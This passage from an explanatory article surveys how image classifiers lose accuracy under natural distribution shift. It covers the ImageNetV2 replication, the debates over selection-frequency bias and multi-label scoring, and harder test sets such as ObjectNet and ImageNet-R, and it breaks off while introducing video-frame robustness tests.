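# Measured accuracy loss of neural networks under natural distribution shift

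## What is measured when accuracy drops under natural shift

Neural networks that classify photographs, tissue slides or product reviews usually make more mistakes on data from a new source than on data resembling their training examples. The new source may be another hospital, a later year, a different camera, or even a second team that collected its images by the same written procedure. Researchers call this change a distribution shift, and they call it natural if the new examples are real and unaltered. They can measure the resulting loss of accuracy by comparing scores on old and new data in several reasonable ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

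### What a test score certifies

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its builders train it on a training set of labelled inputs, then run it on a test set of labelled inputs that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier's label matches the recorded one, and the error rate is the share for which it doesn't.

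Much of the research on natural shift uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that range from dog breeds to household objects. Its makers searched the photo site Flickr for candidate pictures and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. The training set has 1.28 million labelled images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the assumption behind an ordinary test score. There is some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled examples $(x, y)$, and what one would like to know is the error rate of a classifier $f$ over all of $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can compute that, so one computes the error on a finite test set $S$ instead,

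$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{I}[f(x) \neq y],$$

and treats it as an estimate of the error on future examples. As estimates go it is a good one. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one point in either direction, so a drop of five or ten points is very unlikely to be bad luck in the draw.

The interval only covers luck in drawing from $\mathcal{D}$, though. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that a small test error certifies performance on new samples from exactly the same distribution, whereas a kitchen robot has to work in homes that contributed nothing to its training data. Classical theory does offer a bound for a second distribution $\mathcal{D}'$:

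$$|\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}'}(f)| \leq d(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}').$$

Here $d$ is a distance such as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If that distance is 0.3, accuracy could fall by 30 points, stay the same or rise without violating the bound. For collections of photographs, nobody knows $d$. The only practical way to learn how accurate a classifier is on the second source is to test it on labelled data collected there.

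In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data for the same task from a different source. The sources can differ only slightly. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and it still counts as OOD for a network trained on ImageNet. But the sources must be separate. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), which tests image classifiers on four pairs of ID and OOD datasets, first had to remove 501 byte-identical pictures that a collection of pet photographs shared with a collection of dog photographs.

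### What can change between two sources

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if it contains images modified to test robustness. For example, testing on photographs from a wildlife camera that supplied no training data is a natural shift, while adding random noise to the pixels of the old test images is a synthetic one. Synthetic shifts are convenient because they are exactly defined and work on any image, but they are a poor substitute for natural shifts because, as Taori and colleagues found, robustness to them often carries over little or not at all. Unmodified images count as natural however they were selected, so ImageNet-A qualifies even though its makers kept only photographs that one particular network had misclassified.

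Statisticians also classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The joint probability of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ can be factored in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)$, and in each of the usual categories one factor varies while another stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while the distribution of labels given an input, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a more practical example, a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

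In label shift, the classes become more or less common, so $P(Y)$ changes, but each class still looks the same. Medical diagnosis is the standard example, because a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing.

Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, that is, in $P(Y|X)$. It can occur when psychiatrists revise the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness, or when the data come from another part of the United States, where people use a different word for soft drinks. Concept shift makes it hard to judge a network, because the inputs may show no sign of the change. In the textbook's extreme case, the images stay the same but every image labeled "cat" is now labeled "dog". A classifier trained on the old labels would get all of these images wrong, but it would be odd to blame its training.

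Real shifts mix these categories, and datasets from the field are often more usefully described by domain, such as hospital, camera or world region. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats the data as a mixture of domains, $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where $q_d$ is the share of domain $d$. The test set may come from domains absent from the training set, or contain the same domains in different proportions.

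Overall accuracy can fall when the proportions of subgroups in the test set change, even if accuracy on each subgroup stays the same. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a satellite image classifier has 55.3% accuracy on images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa. It would score about 53% on a test set with 90% American and 10% African images, and about 44% on an even split. For data of this kind, Koh and colleagues typically report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which does not depend on these proportions.

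### Four ways to state the loss

The accuracy gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points. The error ratio is the OOD error rate divided by the ID error rate. Both can be computed from two numbers per model, but they can lead to very different conclusions, as they do for three models from Recht and colleagues' study. PNASNet was the most accurate on the original ImageNet test, AlexNet is an early deep network, and Fisher vectors are a method from before deep networks became the dominant approach to the task.

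| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Accuracy gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 27.8 / 17.1 = 1.63 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 56.0 / 43.5 = 1.29 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 75.9 / 64.9 = 1.17 |

PNASNet has the smallest gap of the three models but the largest error ratio. The gap is the number of extra mistakes per hundred images, while the ratio shows how far the original test understated the error rate. A user who planned for 17 errors per hundred images and got 28 might well care more about the ratio.

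Both the gap and the ratio make weak models look more robust than they are. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 equally common classes scores 0.1% on either test set, so its gap is zero and its ratio is one. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a study of systems that predict the movements of road users, compares each system with both its own performance without the shift and a naive baseline, since a weak predictor "can degrade little simply because it had little to lose".

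Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is the better model to deploy on the shifted data, by one point. But B loses 14 points and its error rate rises by a factor of 2.4, while A loses 5 points and its error rate rises by a factor of 1.25. Someone looking for training methods that make networks less sensitive to a change of data source would want to know how A was trained. Ranking models only by accuracy on the shifted test hides A's smaller loss, because models that do better on the standard test tend to do better on the shifted one too. Comparisons therefore need to control for accuracy on the standard test, which is a confounder.

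Their solution is effective robustness, the OOD accuracy of a model beyond what its ID accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with ID accuracy $x$. To get $\beta$, Taori and colleagues take only "standard" models, those trained on the usual ImageNet training set and without any special robustness feature. They put both accuracies of each model through the logit function, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line through the resulting points. (Miller and colleagues use the probit function, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, for the same purpose.)

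A rough calculation can use the simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted to untransformed ImageNetV2 scores: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. Applying it to model B requires extrapolation, since no model in their study scored above 83% on the original test. The line predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. A therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and B of −3.7, even though B is more accurate on the shifted data.

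A model with $\rho = 0$ loses as much accuracy under shift as ordinary models of the same ID accuracy, typically more than ten points on ImageNetV2. The value of $\rho$ depends on which models went into the fit, and it has a clear meaning only where ordinary models follow a common trend. Taori and colleagues allow that under other shifts the baseline might depend on more than ID accuracy, for instance on the network's architecture.

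A high $\rho$ can also come from making a model worse. Suppose some change to the training procedure lowers ID accuracy a lot and OOD accuracy a little less. The new model then sits above the trend line, and nobody should want it. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the modified model $f'$ with the model $f$ that it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

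A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate under shift than the model it was meant to improve. This happened with variants of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on images altered to fool the network. The variants were tested on short runs of similar video frames, and a model was counted as wrong if it failed on any frame of a run. On one such dataset, they had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points, which put them above the trend, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, which made the plain ResNet-50 the better choice. A useful intervention has to make both numbers positive.

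### When a gap counts against the model

All four measures assume that the labels of the new test set are correct. If many labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy on it. Taori and colleagues therefore restrict their natural shifts to test sets whose labels people have reviewed for correctness, so that an ideal classifier should have no substantial accuracy gap.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, reviewed tens of thousands of test images and found that 18.2% of those from the original ImageNet set had more than one correct label. One photograph of a wedding party is labelled "picket fence" because there is a fence in the background. Ordinary (top-1) accuracy counts the answer "gown" as an error. A new test set with more images like this would produce an accuracy gap unrelated to the network's ability to recognise things.

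Accuracy may also drop because the new images are harder, for example because they are darker or more cluttered. Comparing models with people helps test this. On ImageNetV2, five trained people scored within one percentage point of their ImageNet accuracy, while every model's accuracy dropped. Harder images therefore do not explain the models' loss on that dataset.

For many tasks human accuracy can't serve as a control, since few people can, for example, estimate a village's wealth from a satellite image. Koh and colleagues use a different control, which they illustrate with a network that finds wheat heads in field photographs, trained on images from Europe and tested on images from North America. Farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count even for a network trained on local images. A gap between the European and North American scores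 could therefore reflect a harder task rather than the shift. To separate the two, Koh and colleagues hold the test images fixed and vary the training data. Ideally they would train a second network purely on the new source, but there are rarely enough labelled examples, so where they can they train on a mixture of both sources and test on the new one. If that network does well, the new data were learnable, and the original network lacked exposure to them.

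Mixed training shows that this type of network can do equally well on both sources, whereas human scores show only that some classifier can. In a WILDS comparison, the "in-distribution" figure is sometimes the accuracy on the new source of a network trained on part of that source, so the gap is not strictly ID minus OOD accuracy as defined above. Where the mixture is impractical or unnecessary, Koh and colleagues use other comparisons, often the ordinary one between ID and OOD accuracy.

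### Networks that learn from other data first

The definitions so far are for a network that learns its task from one training set. Many networks are now pretrained, which means they are trained on a large general dataset before, or instead of, being trained on the task. Fine-tuning means training the pretrained network further on the task's data, such as labelled slides from one hospital.

Zero-shot classification uses the pretrained network on a task without training it on any of the task's examples. The best-known case is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). In pretraining, CLIP learns to predict which text belongs with which image. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP converts the photograph and the captions into vectors, then picks the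 class whose caption vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

For a model like CLIP, the term "in-distribution" is partly a convention. ImageNet accuracy still serves as its ID accuracy because the task's training data come from ImageNet, but CLIP was not trained on those data, and there is no obvious reason for its training to favour ImageNet over ImageNetV2. A small gap between the two accuracies may therefore reflect the lack of ImageNet training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how models now train on huge, barely curated crawls of the web, so evaluators neither know nor control what a model has already seen. Data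 that are out-of-distribution for ImageNet may be well represented in such a model's training data.

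## The rebuilt ImageNet test set and its 11-point drop

Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues decided to rebuild both. They were worried about gradual overfitting. If many teams keep only the designs that score well on one fixed set of images, those designs may suit those particular images, and their scores will overstate how well they do on new ones.

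### Building both test sets again

CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two datasets, contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails filed under roughly 75,000 search keywords. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, from 2,000 suitable images that remained in the collection. They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and gave the new set the same mix of keywords, because one class can include very different things (the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber"). One author took the role of the students who had picked the original images, following their written instructions, and another took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work. They removed near-duplicates of the old images and ran no classifier on the new ones until they had finished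 collecting.

For ImageNet, the team returned to Flickr and considered only photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Mechanical Turk workers saw the definition of a class and a grid of 48 candidate images, and clicked on every image that showed the class. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on it, which is a rough measure of how plainly the image shows its class. The grids also contained images from the original validation set, which most papers use as their test set, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new images under the same conditions.

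They then drew ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old images. If 40% of the old goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that range. After a manual check for wrong labels, ImageNetV2 had 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the old ones. By that measure the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

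### Every model lost accuracy, and the ranking held

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. PNASNet's drop from 82.9% to 72.2% was among the smaller ones on ImageNet. The best models' top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if any of five guesses matches the label, fell from 96% to 90%. The ImageNet competition winners had scored 89% on that measure in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the loss amounted to about five years of progress.

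The order of the models barely changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third on ImageNet, a close relative moved from fourth to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. On CIFAR-10 the best model kept its place. A straight line fits the scores well on both datasets. For ImageNet it is the line used earlier to estimate effective robustness, with a slope of 1.11. For CIFAR-10 it is steeper:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7$$

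The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet and from 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10. Two CIFAR-10 models that were ten points apart on the old test are therefore about 17 points apart on the new one, because the better model loses less accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before deep networks lost 12.5. However, the older method's errors grew by a smaller factor, 1.9, compared with 2.8 for the best model, whose errors rose from 1.6 to 4.5 per hundred images.

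### Three places the points could have gone

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old error $L_S$ and the new error $L_{S'}$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, drawn from the distributions $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$. Researchers can directly measure only the two errors on the left.

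The generalization gap is the part of the accuracy change due to random chance in drawing the new images. Nobody had tuned a model on those images, so the usual margin of error of about one percentage point applies, which is too small to account for an 11-point drop.

The adaptivity gap is the overfitting that prompted the study. Designers who choose a learning rate or an architecture by its score on $S$ make $L_S$ lower than the true error $L_{\mathcal{D}}$. A single model's drop can't separate this effect from the distribution gap, but the pattern across models can help. Later models have gone through more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so adaptive overfitting should inflate their scores the most. Their gains on the old test would then shrink on the new one, and the fitted line would have a slope below 1, or zero in an extreme case. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 on both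 datasets.

They concede that the argument can't rule out that tuning on the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, since that would not change the slope. Testing for this properly would require unused images from the original collection effort, and they know of none.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests two reasons why so much reuse of the test set did so little harm. Researchers may behave like the Ladder, an algorithm for running competitions that limits how much contestants can learn from the test set. Or the networks people train may be so similar that picking the best of them doesn't lead to overfitting on 10,000 images. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

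That leaves the distribution gap. CIFAR-10 is small enough for quick retraining, so Recht and colleagues used it to try out more specific explanations:

- The old test set contained about 800 near-duplicates of training images, 8% of the total, which models get almost entirely right. For a model with 93% accuracy, solving $0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08$ gives $a = 0.924$ on the remaining images. The duplicates were worth 0.6 points, and such models lost 8 to 9.
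- Retuning a standard network, VGG, for the new images raised its accuracy on them from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. About 1,000 images is very little next to 50,000, so this is weak evidence that exposure wouldn't help.
- A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, hardly better than a coin flip.

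In another check, the researchers reshuffled the old CIFAR-10 training and test images and retrained three models on each new split. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on held-out images that had been training data, close to its 93.6% on the old test set. This is some evidence against a constant adaptivity loss as well, at least on CIFAR-10, because the published designs had presumably been tuned more on the test set than on those images.

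The new CIFAR-10 images are hard to tell from the old ones, yet a VGG network is eight points less accurate on them. Nine graduate students labelled roughly the hardest 5% of both sets and were, on average, 0.8 points more accurate on the new images.

### Easier images bring the old scores back

On ImageNet, the rule for selecting images was a more plausible cause of the drop. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only that rule. One contained images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other contained the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

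| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team had reviewed the labels in all three sets, and on average more than 70% of workers had accepted the images in each. Yet the choice of selection rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best network and the weakest one that came after AlexNet. The drop disappears on the set with the easiest images.

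Recht and colleagues concluded that networks are very sensitive to small details of how a dataset is cleaned. But the same table makes the headline drop of 11.8 points less certain. The comparison is fair only if the new images match the old ones in selection frequency, and the team estimated each image's frequency from about ten clicks or refusals.

### The objection from noisy measurements

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the match was biased and illustrates the problem with coins. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that happened to land heads every time. The two groups match perfectly on the recorded flips, but if the person flips the chosen fair coins again, about half will land tails.

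The old ImageNet images resemble the rigged coins, because they had already passed a filter for images that most workers accept. The Flickr candidates had passed no such filter, and many had low true frequencies. If eight of ten workers accept an old image, its true frequency is probably 0.8 or higher. If eight of ten accept a Flickr candidate, it is more likely that a worse image got lucky. In symbols, the probability of a true frequency $s$ given a measured frequency $\hat{s}$ is

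$$p_i(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{p_i(s)\, p(\hat{s} \mid s)}{p_i(\hat{s})},$$

which depends on the source $i$ through $p_i(s)$, the spread of true frequencies in that source. The measurements can be right on average for every single image and the matching will still favour harder new ones.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which true frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters $(\alpha, \beta)$ for Flickr and $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for ImageNet, and $n$ workers judge each image. The matched set then turns out to be a mixture:

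$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the supposedly matched set follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution. Using more workers reduces that share, but no finite number eliminates it.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image and with old and new images mixed in the same grids. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than in the first study, probably because they screened their workers. The screening is unlikely to explain the difference between the sets, because the workers couldn't tell which images were new. The original team's data also suggest that noise caused part of the drop. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the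 drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

To correct the drop, one asks how accurate a model would be on new images reweighted to have the old images' true frequencies:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{adjusted}} = \int \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{correct} \mid s]\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)\, ds.$$

Using the frequencies from 40 workers cuts the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but those frequencies are still somewhat noisy. The jackknife, which estimates bias by recomputing a result with one observation left out at a time, brings the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting an explicit model of the true frequencies brings it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

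The correction also changes the slope on ImageNet from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, so the slope no longer supports the finding that better ImageNet models lose fewer points. The case against overfitting is also weaker, but part of it still holds, because a slope near 1 means that gains on the old test carried over about one for one. The objection does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, which was built without matching images on crowdsourced frequencies.

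The models may not account for all of the remaining 3.6-point drop either. Some workers click on images more readily than others, whatever the images show, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. The original images also passed two rounds of judgement, one when ImageNet was built and one in the replication, while the new images passed only the one in the replication.

Still, the correction explains the drop only in the sense that ImageNetV2 contains more images that crowd workers hesitate over, and networks do badly on such images. A competent classifier might handle them easily, as trained people do.

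### People on the same images

Shankar and colleagues spent a year preparing a fair comparison between people and networks. Many ImageNet images have several correct labels, so they first had to fix the scoring. They collected the top predictions of 72 networks on 40,683 images from both test sets, which gave 182,597 distinct predictions. Over three months, three reviewers marked each one right or wrong. The new measure, multi-label accuracy, counts an answer as correct if it matches any label the reviewers accepted.

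The five human labellers then trained on ImageNet images that the test would not use. They practised on the classes they found hardest and wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart. In the test, they labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. Afterwards they also reviewed the human answers, which were mixed with network predictions so that nobody could favour their own.

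| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp, trained partly on adversarial images | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

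(The gaps come from unrounded scores.) FixRes beat two of the five people on the old images and none on the new ones. Accuracy dropped by 5 to 8 points across all 72 networks. The contrast between people and networks is sharper on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which don't require knowledge of dog breeds. On these classes, the five people scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on both sets, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

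With 1,000 images per set, sampling error on any one person's gap is about two points, so the experiment can't exclude a small human drop. The labellers were also hardly neutral. All five were among the study's six authors, four of whom had built ImageNetV2, so at least three of the labellers had helped build it. Persons A, B and C had reviewed the test images about a year before and relied on the long break to forget them. But D and E had never seen the images, and their gaps were no different. If anything, the training should have favoured the old test, because all the practice images came from it.

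These labelers were also experts with a manual, whereas selection frequency is based on quick judgments by crowd workers. This difference may reconcile the two studies, because an image that makes a hurried worker hesitate can still be easy for someone who knows the classes and spends half a minute on it.

### How far wrong labels matter

Multi-label scoring shrank the networks' drop from 11–14 points to 5–8, so part of the original figure came from marking correct answers wrong. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much more of the drop to this. They tested 315 networks and found top-1 drops of roughly 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the difference between the two sets fell to 0–11 points, and it was under one point for 78 networks. In their data, about 48% of ImageNetV2 images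 have several valid labels, versus about 16% of the original images.

That contrast looks too large to be real. The labels for the old images come from Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, while those for ImageNetV2 come from a separate project, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). If the second project accepted extra labels more readily, networks would get more credit on the new images, and the gap would close only because of the labeling. Shankar and colleagues had the same people label both sets. In a sample of those images cited by Anzaku and colleagues, 30.0% of the originals and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images had more than one label. This difference is much smaller than the contrast between the two projects' labels, so the estimate of 5 to 8 points is more trustworthy, although it covers only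 networks published up to 2020.

The original labels have other faults besides being incomplete. Beyer and colleagues found that recent networks had improved much less on their new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that some progress on ImageNet came from learning its labelling habits. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used expert labellers and merged overlapping classes. According to Anzaku and colleagues, nearly half of the apparent mistakes by top networks that that paper examined were valid answers. In the largest effort so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images have several valid labels and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

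These errors lowered some models' measured accuracy far more than others'. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 images from 625 classes and rescored 13 models. Multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input, gained the most. PaliGemma 2 rose by 10.8 points, from 37.1% to 47.9%, and GPT-4o by 6.0, from 76.4% to 82.4%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet labels changed by −0.1 to +1.3 points. EVA-02, the best of these classifiers, led GPT-4o by 13.7 points on the old labels and by 7.7 on the new ones.

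Part of the gain comes from the scoring. Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that show no ImageNet class, which most helps models that used to miss the arbitrary label. But the models also differ in what they have learned. On images where the annotators replaced the old label with a single new one, GPT-4o matched the new label 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. A network trained on ImageNet learns the habits of the dataset's labellers, including some of their mistakes, which raises its score on the old test.

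The new labels are also open to revision. When annotators rechecked images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their corrected labels, they accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases, either in place of their own label or in addition to it.

Wrong labels in the original ImageNet test set explain little of the drop on ImageNetV2. Correcting them hardly changes the scores of ImageNet-trained networks, and where the scores rise, the drop becomes slightly larger. Label errors matter more when comparing different kinds of model. If they lower a multimodal model's measured ImageNet accuracy by six points, a shifted test set with cleaner labels will make the model appear to have effective robustness that it lacks.

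### How much of the drop belongs to the networks

Neural networks lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. About half of that drop comes from scoring that accepts only one label per image. When every correct label counts, the networks still lose 5 to 8 points, while trained people lose about half a point on the same images.

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that networks would lose 3.6 points on new images that crowd workers find exactly as clear as the old ones. The 8.1 points they remove are a fault in the replication, because ImageNetV2 was supposed to match the original and doesn't. That fault doesn't excuse the networks, which fail on many images that a careful person gets right. A photograph with several objects is probably also one that workers hesitate over, so the two corrections overlap to an unknown extent and can't both be subtracted from the same drop.

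Overfitting to the old test images probably contributed little to the drop. The evidence for this is now stronger on CIFAR-10, which has a slope of 1.69 and reshuffled splits, than on ImageNet, where the corrected slope can't be distinguished from 1.

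## Harder image test sets and the 204-model comparison

Networks lost accuracy even when Recht and colleagues tried to change nothing about ImageNet. Around the same time, other teams built test sets that deliberately change something, such as the angle of the object or the medium of the picture. The drops were much larger, up to about 90 points, though they don't all measure the same thing. The networks in this section date from 2012 to 2020, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

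### Household objects in odd positions

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong, and a network trained on photographs from Flickr can exploit these habits. To avoid them, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app named an object without showing a picture of one, then randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so that these would reveal little about the object. To show the rotation, the app laid an animated box with labelled faces over the camera view, and the worker lined the object up with it.

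Almost 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 images for ObjectNet, and the team kept 50,000 after checking every one by hand. In 23% of submissions, workers who didn't have the object photographed a screen instead. ObjectNet covers 313 classes, but only the 113 that are also in ImageNet can be used to test a network trained on ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

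Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), and found accuracy 40 to 45 percentage points lower on their test set than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both, but a large gap remained. In some ways their test images are easier than ImageNet's, since most objects are centred and unobstructed.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the comparison was unfair because ImageNet photographs often show a single object in close-up, whereas many ObjectNet images show a cluttered room. He drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed part alone. They scored 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole images. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. However, his code did worse on whole images than the original team's code, which was not yet public, so the improvement over the published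 scores was only 10 to 15 points. Adding 30 points to the best published ObjectNet score would still leave a gap of at least 15 points.

The boxed gap is probably too small, because the boxes give networks help that they don't get on ImageNet, where they are scored on whole images. Borji also found that some labels are wrong and that people can hardly recognise some of the objects, which makes the original gap too large. For networks of that period, the loss was somewhere between 15 and 45 points, depending partly on whether finding the right object in a cluttered scene counts as part of the task.

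### Drawings, toys and embroidery

ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Two later test sets consist of images that this rule excluded.

Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant pictures by hand. The set has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, including flipped and rotated copies where a class had too few sketches. AlexNet's accuracy is 56.5% on ImageNet but was 12.0% on the sketches. Wang and colleagues suspect that networks rely too much on local patterns such as texture. For example, AlexNet labelled one sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, probably because of the fur.

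ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos, sculptures and plush toys. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected most of the images from Flickr. Crowd workers checked them first, then graduate students. A ResNet-50 had 92.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes and 36.1% on the renditions, a gap of 56 points. Accuracy on the photographs was so high because the team chose classes that are hard to confuse, leaving out near-identical breeds of terrier. The gap therefore can't be compared directly with one measured on all 1,000 classes.

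### Frames a third of a second apart

Networks can also change their answer when the picture has barely changed. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one "anchor" frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Four experts compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor and discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the label was wrong or the scene had visibly changed. The remaining frames form two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, named after the video collections they come from.

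The usual score on these sets, called pm-10 accuracy, gives a network credit for a video only if it is right on every accepted neighbour of the anchor:

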